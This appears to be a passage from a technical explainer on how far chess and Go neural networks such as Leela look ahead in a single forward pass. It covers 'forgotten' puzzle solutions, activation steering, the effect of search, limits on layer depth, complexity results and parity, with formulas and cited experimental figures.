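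At the start of a forgotten puzzle, the value head puts the solver's winning chance at only 21.6% on average. After the correct move, the average is 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low starting value with an equation from reinforcement learning. If $\pi(m)$ is the policy head's probability for move $m$, and $V_m$ is the value head's estimate of the winning chance after that move, the starting value should be about

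$$V \approx \sum_m \pi(m)\,V_m$$

This sum averages 23.0%, close to the actual 21.6%. The solution contributes more than half of it, although its average probability is only 16.9%. A low value at the start can therefore mean that the network is unlikely to play the winning move, even if it would recognize the win afterwards. This further weakens the argument that p.b. based on Leela's low values for composed problems.

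### A preference for safe moves

Because the network so often replaces sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favour safety. They tested this with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016 whose evaluation adds up handwritten terms for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the moves it favours would change each term, averaged over 10,000 positions from computer games.

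Early and middle layers tend to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king, while late layers give more weight to king safety and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the errors, the researchers changed the network's activity directly, a technique called steering. They calculated the direction in which a change at a given layer would most increase the output's preference for a term, averaged over ordinary game positions. They then added a fixed amount to the list for every square:

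$$h' = h + \alpha\,n\,v$$

In this formula, $v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $n$ is the average length of the layer's lists, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The best setting was $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, which made reducing the opponent's threats count less in the network's choice of move.

With this setting, the network's accuracy on the shared 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.5%, although it failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. The gain persisted when the researchers chose the setting on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other. Random directions, tuned in the same way, helped much less. The setting also recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose it.

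This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. But steering also fixed puzzles that no layer had solved, so the 71.7% does not measure how often the network had already found the solution. In the earlier version of the paper, steering corrected 61.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the shared set and 33.5% of those that no layer had solved, for a total of 510 corrected puzzles. These figures imply that about 450 of the network's roughly 1,140 failures on the set, or two in five, were forgotten puzzles.

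Steering might work simply by making captures and checks more likely, which often helps in puzzles. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each of 31 Stockfish terms tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that track them more closely tended to work better for steering, but the correlation was moderate (0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles). Three of the four safety terms, including the one for the opponent's threats, worked clearly better than this relationship predicts.

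### What search and training would have done

With a little search, Leela finds the correct first move in most forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search with the normal network and with a version whose policy head reads layer 13. Both versions used the full network for the value head. The table shows how often each played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles.

| Visits | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
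|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal policy head | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Policy head reading layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The normal network starts at zero accuracy because of how the researchers selected the puzzles. With eight visits, it solves more than half of them, because the search can try the winning move and use the value head's more accurate estimate of the resulting position.

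Leela's policy head is trained to match the distribution of visits in a search, and that search would also have favored the solutions to the forgotten puzzles. With the settings of the original training run, the search stopped after a median of 861 visits. The solution was its top move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles and received 93% of the target probability on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained to play the solution.

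The network has to use the same parameters for every position, and most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad. A last layer that plays down sacrifices can therefore improve its play overall while causing errors in puzzles. Layer 13 was closer than the output to the training target on 77.5% of forgotten puzzles but only 7.3% of solved ones. Choosing moves from layer 13 instead of the output would also lower the network's rating by about 600 points. Miłosz and colleagues similarly found that training a Leela network on puzzles improved its accuracy but made it much weaker in games.

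### Could a liking for checks and captures explain the early answers?

An intermediate layer may favour the right move only because it is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Early layers often favour such moves whether or not they work, and the solution starts with one in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles.

The definition of a forgotten puzzle also gives the network several chances to be right. Suppose a position has four tempting captures and checks, and the network's preference amounts to three independent random choices among them as the layers progress. The correct move would come first at least once with probability

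$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 58\%$$

Real layers are not independent, but a correct answer at a single layer is weak evidence that the network has calculated anything.

The queen sacrifice on f1 shows both effects. At layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and the winning one happens to lead, which requires no look-ahead. By layer 12, the winning capture has 88.3% and the other three have about 6% together, so a general bias toward captures can no longer explain the choice. In the earlier version of the paper, cutting the look-ahead connection in L12H12 lowered the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

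Filtering with the weaker network gives some protection against easy answers, but that network may also underrate sacrifices and so reject a move that a simple rule of preferring captures would find.

The best test is to disable look-ahead and see whether the correct move loses its lead at layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues ran this test on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move led at that layer. Cutting the one connection in head L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% for cutting all 4,095 other connections in the head and 5.8% for cutting only the strongest of those. When they also cut the corresponding connection in head L13H3, the share rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for cutting the strongest other connections in both heads.

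Look-ahead therefore determines the intermediate answer in a substantial share of these puzzles. The researchers consider their figures lower bounds because information about the second move can also travel by other routes.

The correct move ranked first at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Among these, cutting both connections removed it from first place in 32.2%, compared with 8.4% for the control cuts. The difference is about 900 puzzles, or a tenth of all the forgotten ones. Look-ahead probably found the solution in a larger share than this, but the experiments do not establish that it did so in most forgotten puzzles. Where the correct move ranked first only at earlier layers, a bias toward checks and captures remains a plausible explanation.

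### What forgetting does to a fall-off curve

About 2,000 of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two, which end only two plies after the first move. The evidence for look-ahead in Leela is strongest at this distance, so many of these errors probably do not come from failing to look far enough. Accuracy at short distances can therefore understate how far ahead the network looks.

Forgetting could also change the slope of the curve. Let $s$ be the share of puzzles in which the network works out the right move internally, and $k$ the share of those in which the move survives to the output. Ignoring lucky guesses, accuracy is

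$$a = s \times k$$

As an invented example, suppose $s$ is 95% for both mates in two and mates in four, but $k$ falls from 98% to 75% because the longer mates more often start with a sacrifice. Accuracy then falls from 93% to 71%, although the network looks ahead equally well at both lengths.

Sandmann and colleagues do not report how often forgetting occurs at each solution length, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can't be estimated from their set of forgotten puzzles, because every extra move in a solution has to pass the 50% rule, which makes long puzzles less likely to qualify. Researchers could apply the same steering to unfiltered mates of each length and compare the gains. They would also need to test similar positions in which the sacrifice fails, because a network that had only become more likely to sacrifice would also improve on the mates.

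## What limits look-ahead in a single pass, and what fall-off would each limit produce?

A network that finds a sacrifice and then rejects it fails when it chooses its final move. A network could also fail because it stops looking after a certain number of moves, makes a mistake along a line it follows internally, or never learned the pattern. Each limit would make accuracy fall with depth in a different way.

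### Four limits and their curves

The table shows the share of problems in which a network would find the first move without guessing. Depth is the number of moves the solver needs. The second row follows from a formula, and the other rows are invented examples.

| Limit | Depth 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon of three moves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 7% chance of error at each step | 93% | 86% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
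| Pattern recall | 95% | 80% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Bias in the final choice | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the horizon is fixed, accuracy stays level up to that depth and then drops to guessing. The drop would be gradual if the horizon varied from puzzle to puzzle, for example because a network can follow forced replies further than open ones. Accuracy at depth $d$ would then be the share of puzzles in which the horizon is at least $d$, so the curve could fall at almost any rate.

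In an internal chain, every step depends on the one before. If each step is correct with probability $q$, the network finds the first move at depth $d$ with probability $q^d$. The formula resembles the one for whole-puzzle accuracy, but these steps take place within one forward pass, so errors in them lower first-move accuracy too. Each extra step lowers accuracy by less than the one before. With $q = 0.93$, the second, third and fourth steps lower it by 6.5, 6.1 and 5.6 percentage points. The losses still shrink with depth when accuracy is averaged over puzzles with different error rates.

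Whole-puzzle scoring makes the same chain look much worse. In a mate in $N$, the solver chooses a move at distance $N$, then at $N-1$, and so on down to one. If errors at different turns are independent, the network solves the puzzle with probability

$$q^{N+(N-1)+\dots+1} = q^{N(N+1)/2}$$

With $q = 0.93$, this gives 93%, 80%, 65%, 48% and 34% for mates in one to five.

If a network solves tactics by recalling patterns, its accuracy is higher for motifs that were more common in training. Accuracy usually falls with depth because long combinations are rare, but a common four-move motif can be easier than a rare three-move one.

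A bias against certain moves in the network's final choice causes errors at every depth. Accuracy stays flat if problems of every depth are equally likely to start with those moves, and falls with depth if longer problems start with them more often.

### Correcting for guesses

Measured accuracy includes answers that the network found by a shortcut, such as always preferring a check. Let $A$ be the observed accuracy, $g$ the share of problems that shortcuts solve, and $s$ the share of the remaining problems that the network solves. Then

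$$A = g + (1-g)s \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

The video model that Razlighi and colleagues trained found the first move in 42.2% of the 462 puzzles that needed a search depth of 6 or more. Their simple rule of playing a mate, the best capture or a check found 20.6%. With these numbers,

$$s = \frac{0.422-0.206}{1-0.206} \approx 0.27$$

Applying the same correction to each group of puzzles, using the rule's accuracy in that group, gives 47% at required depth 1, 31% at depths 2–3, and 27% in each of the three deeper groups. The corrected curve is still flat at the deep end, although the deepest group is small enough that its figure could easily be off by 10 points.

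The formula assumes that the network solves every problem the rule solves. If the network misses some of those, it must solve more of the others to reach the same total, so it solves at least 27% of the problems the rule gets wrong.

The true figure for look-ahead could be lower, however, because the formula also assumes that the rule captures every shortcut the network has. A trained network probably has better ones, such as favoring the kinds of sacrifice that tend to work against an exposed king. If its shortcuts solved 35% of the deep puzzles, $s$ would be only 11%, and if they solved 42%, $s$ would be close to zero.

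### Testing for recall

Razlighi and colleagues checked how much their image model depends on having seen a similar position. In 763 test puzzles, the nearest training position differed on at most four of the 64 squares. Copying the move from that position was right 52.9% of the time, and the image model was right 61.9%. In 1,757 puzzles where the nearest position differed on 13 to 16 squares, copying was right only 8.7% of the time, but the model was still right 50.4%.

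The model therefore does much more than look up positions. It could still rely on memorized motifs, because the same mating pattern can occur on two boards that differ on many squares. Testing for this would require counting how often each pattern appeared in training.

Razlighi and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to pick the open corridor in their mazes, and its results show how recall can produce a flat curve. After 12 passes through the training mazes, it chose correctly in every test maze with the same layout, whether the wall was one cell away or twelve. When the corridors met at a right angle, it was right only 58.0% of the time and often walked into a wall. A video model that had learned to draw the route was right 94.0% of the time in the new layout. A rule that works in only one kind of position can therefore produce perfect accuracy at every distance.

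### How many steps fit into a fixed number of layers?

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit with a task in which every step matters. In one version, a transformer reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and must report the combined effect of applying them in order.

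Four-layer networks were accurate on short lists of rearrangements, but their accuracy collapsed as the lists grew longer. With more layers, the collapse came at longer lengths. Networks that output the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. The results without these intermediate outputs closely resemble the curve for a fixed horizon.

Chess tactics may need fewer consecutive steps than this task. A network can examine several lines in parallel, and it can recognize a familiar mating pattern without working through every move that leads to it. The number of layers therefore does not directly determine how many plies ahead the network can look.

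Distance on the board also limits a convolutional network. With ordinary 3×3 convolutions, information needs seven layers to cross a chessboard and 18 to cross a Go board. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limit in networks that read a string of zeros and ones and report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Networks with fewer than $N$ layers could learn this for strings of $N$ digits only if their convolutions skipped some positions.

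Large Go networks might misread a ladder because it has too many steps. A network that followed the 59-ply ladder described earlier at one ply per layer would need 59 layers. Distance alone cannot explain the misreading, because these networks have enough layers to carry information across the board.

Attention removes the problem of distance and may also allow a network to look more than one step further with each layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers that look for a route through a set of points connected by arrows. They proved that a transformer with $k$ layers, for $k \geq 3$, can look ahead

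$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. The horizon grows this quickly because each additional layer can double the distance covered. If the network already knows which points can be reached in four steps from every point, it can combine this information to find those within eight. With 15 layers, the formula gives a horizon of 4,097 steps.

This result shows what a transformer can do with suitably chosen parameters, not what it would learn from training on chess. Ma and Sojoudi analysed training only for two-layer networks. Their transformer also receives a complete list of the arrows, whereas a chess network has to work out the position each move leads to. Finding a route is easier than finding a forced win, which has to work against every reply.

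The number of possible positions may limit look-ahead more than the number of layers does. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 24 million sequences of five plies. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied represents the whole position with about 49,000 numbers after each layer. It can't store every line separately, so it has to concentrate on a few or treat many alike. If so, a mate in five with few defences would be easier for the network than a mate in three with many.

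Proofs of this kind also cannot show that a network has too few layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers are enough to decide whether a route connects two of $n$ points. That comes to 30 layers for 64 points, but the proof does not rule out 15 being enough. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy hardly changed beyond eight layers when they kept the number of parameters fixed.

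### Chess and Go on growing boards

Complexity theory is the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Theorists therefore study chess and Go on boards of any size and ask whether the player to move can force a win. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) reviews the main results.

| Problem | Difficulty as the board grows |
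|---|---|
| Chess without a limit on game length | EXP-complete |
| Chess with a draw after a long period without progress | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess in which no position may repeat | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go under Japanese rules | EXP-complete |
| Whether a ladder works | PSPACE-complete |
| Life-and-death problems | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. EXP allows exponentially growing time, and EXPSPACE allows exponentially growing memory. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class.

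The complexity of Go under Chinese rules, which forbid repeating a position, is still an open question. Bläser and Czerner proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete if the input also includes a compact description of the earlier positions. *Playing Games with Algorithms* classifies life-and-death problems as NP-complete, which is lower than the table's classification, but only for certain restricted forms.

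Without a drawing rule, judging chess positions on boards of every size is an EXP-complete problem, which no method can solve in polynomial time. A forward pass through a fixed number of layers takes only polynomial time, so a single network of this kind cannot judge every such position correctly.

This proves nothing about an 8×8 chess board or a 19×19 Go board, because each has a finite number of positions. In principle, a large enough table could list the right move for every position, and looking up a move would require no calculation.

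The results also concern the worst positions theorists can construct. Bläser and Czerner quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, who proved that chess is EXP-complete and thought that players would have a hard time reaching the positions used in the proof. The classification depends on rules about very long games, which don't affect most mates in four.

Fixing the length of the mate makes even the growing-board problem much easier. A program can find a mate in $N$ by trying every sequence of $2N-1$ plies, and for any fixed $N$ the number of these sequences grows only polynomially with the size of the board. Even so, on a normal board there are already about 20 trillion sequences for a mate in five.

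### Giving a network more steps

Researchers can change the amount of computation to test whether a shortage of steps causes the errors. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with recurrent networks, which run the same block of layers repeatedly and can run it more times after training without adding parameters.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 Lichess puzzles rated below 1385 and tested them on 100,000 harder ones, scoring only the first move. The recurrent networks found the correct move more often than ordinary networks of comparable depth, and they improved further when run for more iterations than in training. The researchers call the chess gains modest compared with those in their other tasks. In mazes, for example, five extra iterations raised accuracy from about 50% to more than 70%.

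In one chess example, the network gives every square the same score after the first iteration. By the fifteenth, it favours a queen check on h2 and several moves by a rook on d8. It then settles on the rook, and finally on the square the rook moves to.

The recurrent networks were already more accurate than ordinary networks on easy puzzles (92% against 84%), so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of extra iterations. The improvement a recurrent network gets from extra iterations is better evidence because it compares the network with itself, but the puzzles were harder by rating, not necessarily deeper. Schwarzschild and colleagues doubt that ratings are a good measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

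Running the block many more times eventually made the networks worse. To prevent this, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, gave the network the original position again at every iteration and trained it to improve partial solutions from any starting point. Together, these changes raised accuracy by about 4% on puzzles slightly harder than the training set. Accuracy also stayed stable as iterations increased, whereas the other recurrent networks became much less accurate after about 70 iterations.

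The same changes had a far larger effect in mazes. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes when they ran for more iterations. A maze solver can apply the same local rule everywhere, so extra iterations let it solve a larger maze. The smaller gains in chess suggest either that most errors on harder puzzles are not caused by too few steps, or that the networks did not learn a search procedure they could keep repeating.

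Neither study reports accuracy by mate length. If the number of computation steps is the limit, extra iterations should help most on long mates, and accuracy should start to decline at a longer mate length. If the network doesn't know the right pattern, extra iterations should help little at any length.

More computation does not help if it only changes how a network selects its answer. Razlighi and colleagues' image generators became less accurate when they used more steps to remove noise from the image, even on hard puzzles. The generators choose a move early in this process, and most of the later steps only sharpen the image.

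### When one extra move changes the result

A calculation can also be hard because it depends on parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Zhou and Riis (2022) argue in *Impartial Games* that AlphaZero-style networks are poor at learning parity, and demonstrate this with the game of Nim.

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The heap sizes, written in binary, determine who is winning. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player to move is losing. Adding another heap of 1 makes the position a win for that player.

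This calculation depends on every heap. If one heap is hidden, it may be impossible to tell from the others who is winning, whereas seeing part of a chess or Go position usually helps. A network therefore gains little from evaluating only part of a Nim position, and early errors in self-play make the training signal even less reliable. Zhou and Riis found that their program could handle Nim only with fewer than ten heaps. On larger boards, its value head did no better than guessing.

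They then looked for related weaknesses in an older, convolutional Leela network and give three examples.

- **A mate in two.** White sacrifices the queen on g8, Black captures it, and a knight gives mate on f7. The policy head gave the queen move 16.0% and the immediate knight move 60.7%. Leela found the mate after searching 15 positions.
- **A pawn ending that works like Nim.** On one side of the board, whoever has to move first loses, so the result depends on who runs out of spare pawn moves on the other side. Moving a pawn to c4 wins, but the policy head gave this move 20.7% and a losing pawn move to a4 50.4%.
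- **A mate in five.** The policy head gave the winning rook move 16.5% and a rook check 35.9%. Leela still had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions.

Only the pawn ending clearly depends on parity. Even there, the value head put White's winning chances at 90.3% after the right move and 18.4% after the wrong one, so the network could distinguish the two moves one ply later. The mate in two is a smothered mate, a well-known pattern, and a bias against sacrifices or a failure to calculate would explain the error equally well. The mate in five shows how a misleading policy head can hinder a search, but Zhou and Riis do not connect it with counting.

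Schwarzschild and colleagues' odd-or-even task also suggests that parity is hard to learn mainly when the network is trained only on the final result. Their training targets included the answer at every intermediate position, and their networks solved strings of the training length almost perfectly. In Razlighi and colleagues' mazes, learning to draw the route helped in a similar way.

If parity were an important limit in chess, errors would cluster in positions where a spare move decides the game, such as pawn endings, whatever their depth. Pawn against pawn had the highest error rate, about 0.44%, of the four-piece endgames that Haque and colleagues tested. But these positions could also be hard for other reasons, such as having fewer correct moves, and the researchers did not separate out the positions where a spare move decides the game.

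### Which curves fit?

Leela's accuracy on forced mates falls faster with depth than a constant chance of error at each step would predict. An error rate that matches its 98.8% on mates in two would give about 94% on mates in five under whole-puzzle scoring, but Miłosz and colleagues measured 58.0%. The fall is also too gradual to fit a single fixed horizon. It would fit a horizon that varies between puzzles, or recall of patterns from training if the longer patterns were rarer there.

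The first-move accuracy of Razlighi and colleagues' video model is closer to the curve for step errors. It was 92%, 87% and 77% on mates in one, two and three, where the formula gives 93%, 86% and 80%. On mates in four or more it was 64%, below the formula's 75% for mates in four, but that group is small and includes longer mates.

The same model's accuracy is nearly flat at required search depths above 1. This is evidence against both accumulating errors and a horizon within that range, but it is weak evidence because nominal depth is a poor measure of plies.

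Endgame errors at rare depths are consistent with pattern recall. In some mates in two, Leela rates the winning move highly at first but then picks another, which is consistent with a bias in the final choice. Results on composed problems don't clearly fit any of the four curves, because the first moves of the longer mates may have been easier to guess.

Current data don't show whether a limited horizon or pattern recall explains Leela's decline in accuracy on longer mates. To separate the two, researchers would need to count how often each mating pattern occurred in the training games and compare long and short mates that were equally common. They would also need to measure how often the final layers reject the solution at each mate length, since a bias against the solution that was stronger for long mates would produce the same decline.

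Average accuracy also cannot distinguish a horizon that varies between puzzles from a chance of error that rises with each step. Ladders of adjustable length could help separate the two. A network with a horizon should read each ladder correctly up to some length and fail at every greater length, while a network that makes random errors along the way should sometimes fail on a short version of a ladder and succeed on a longer one.
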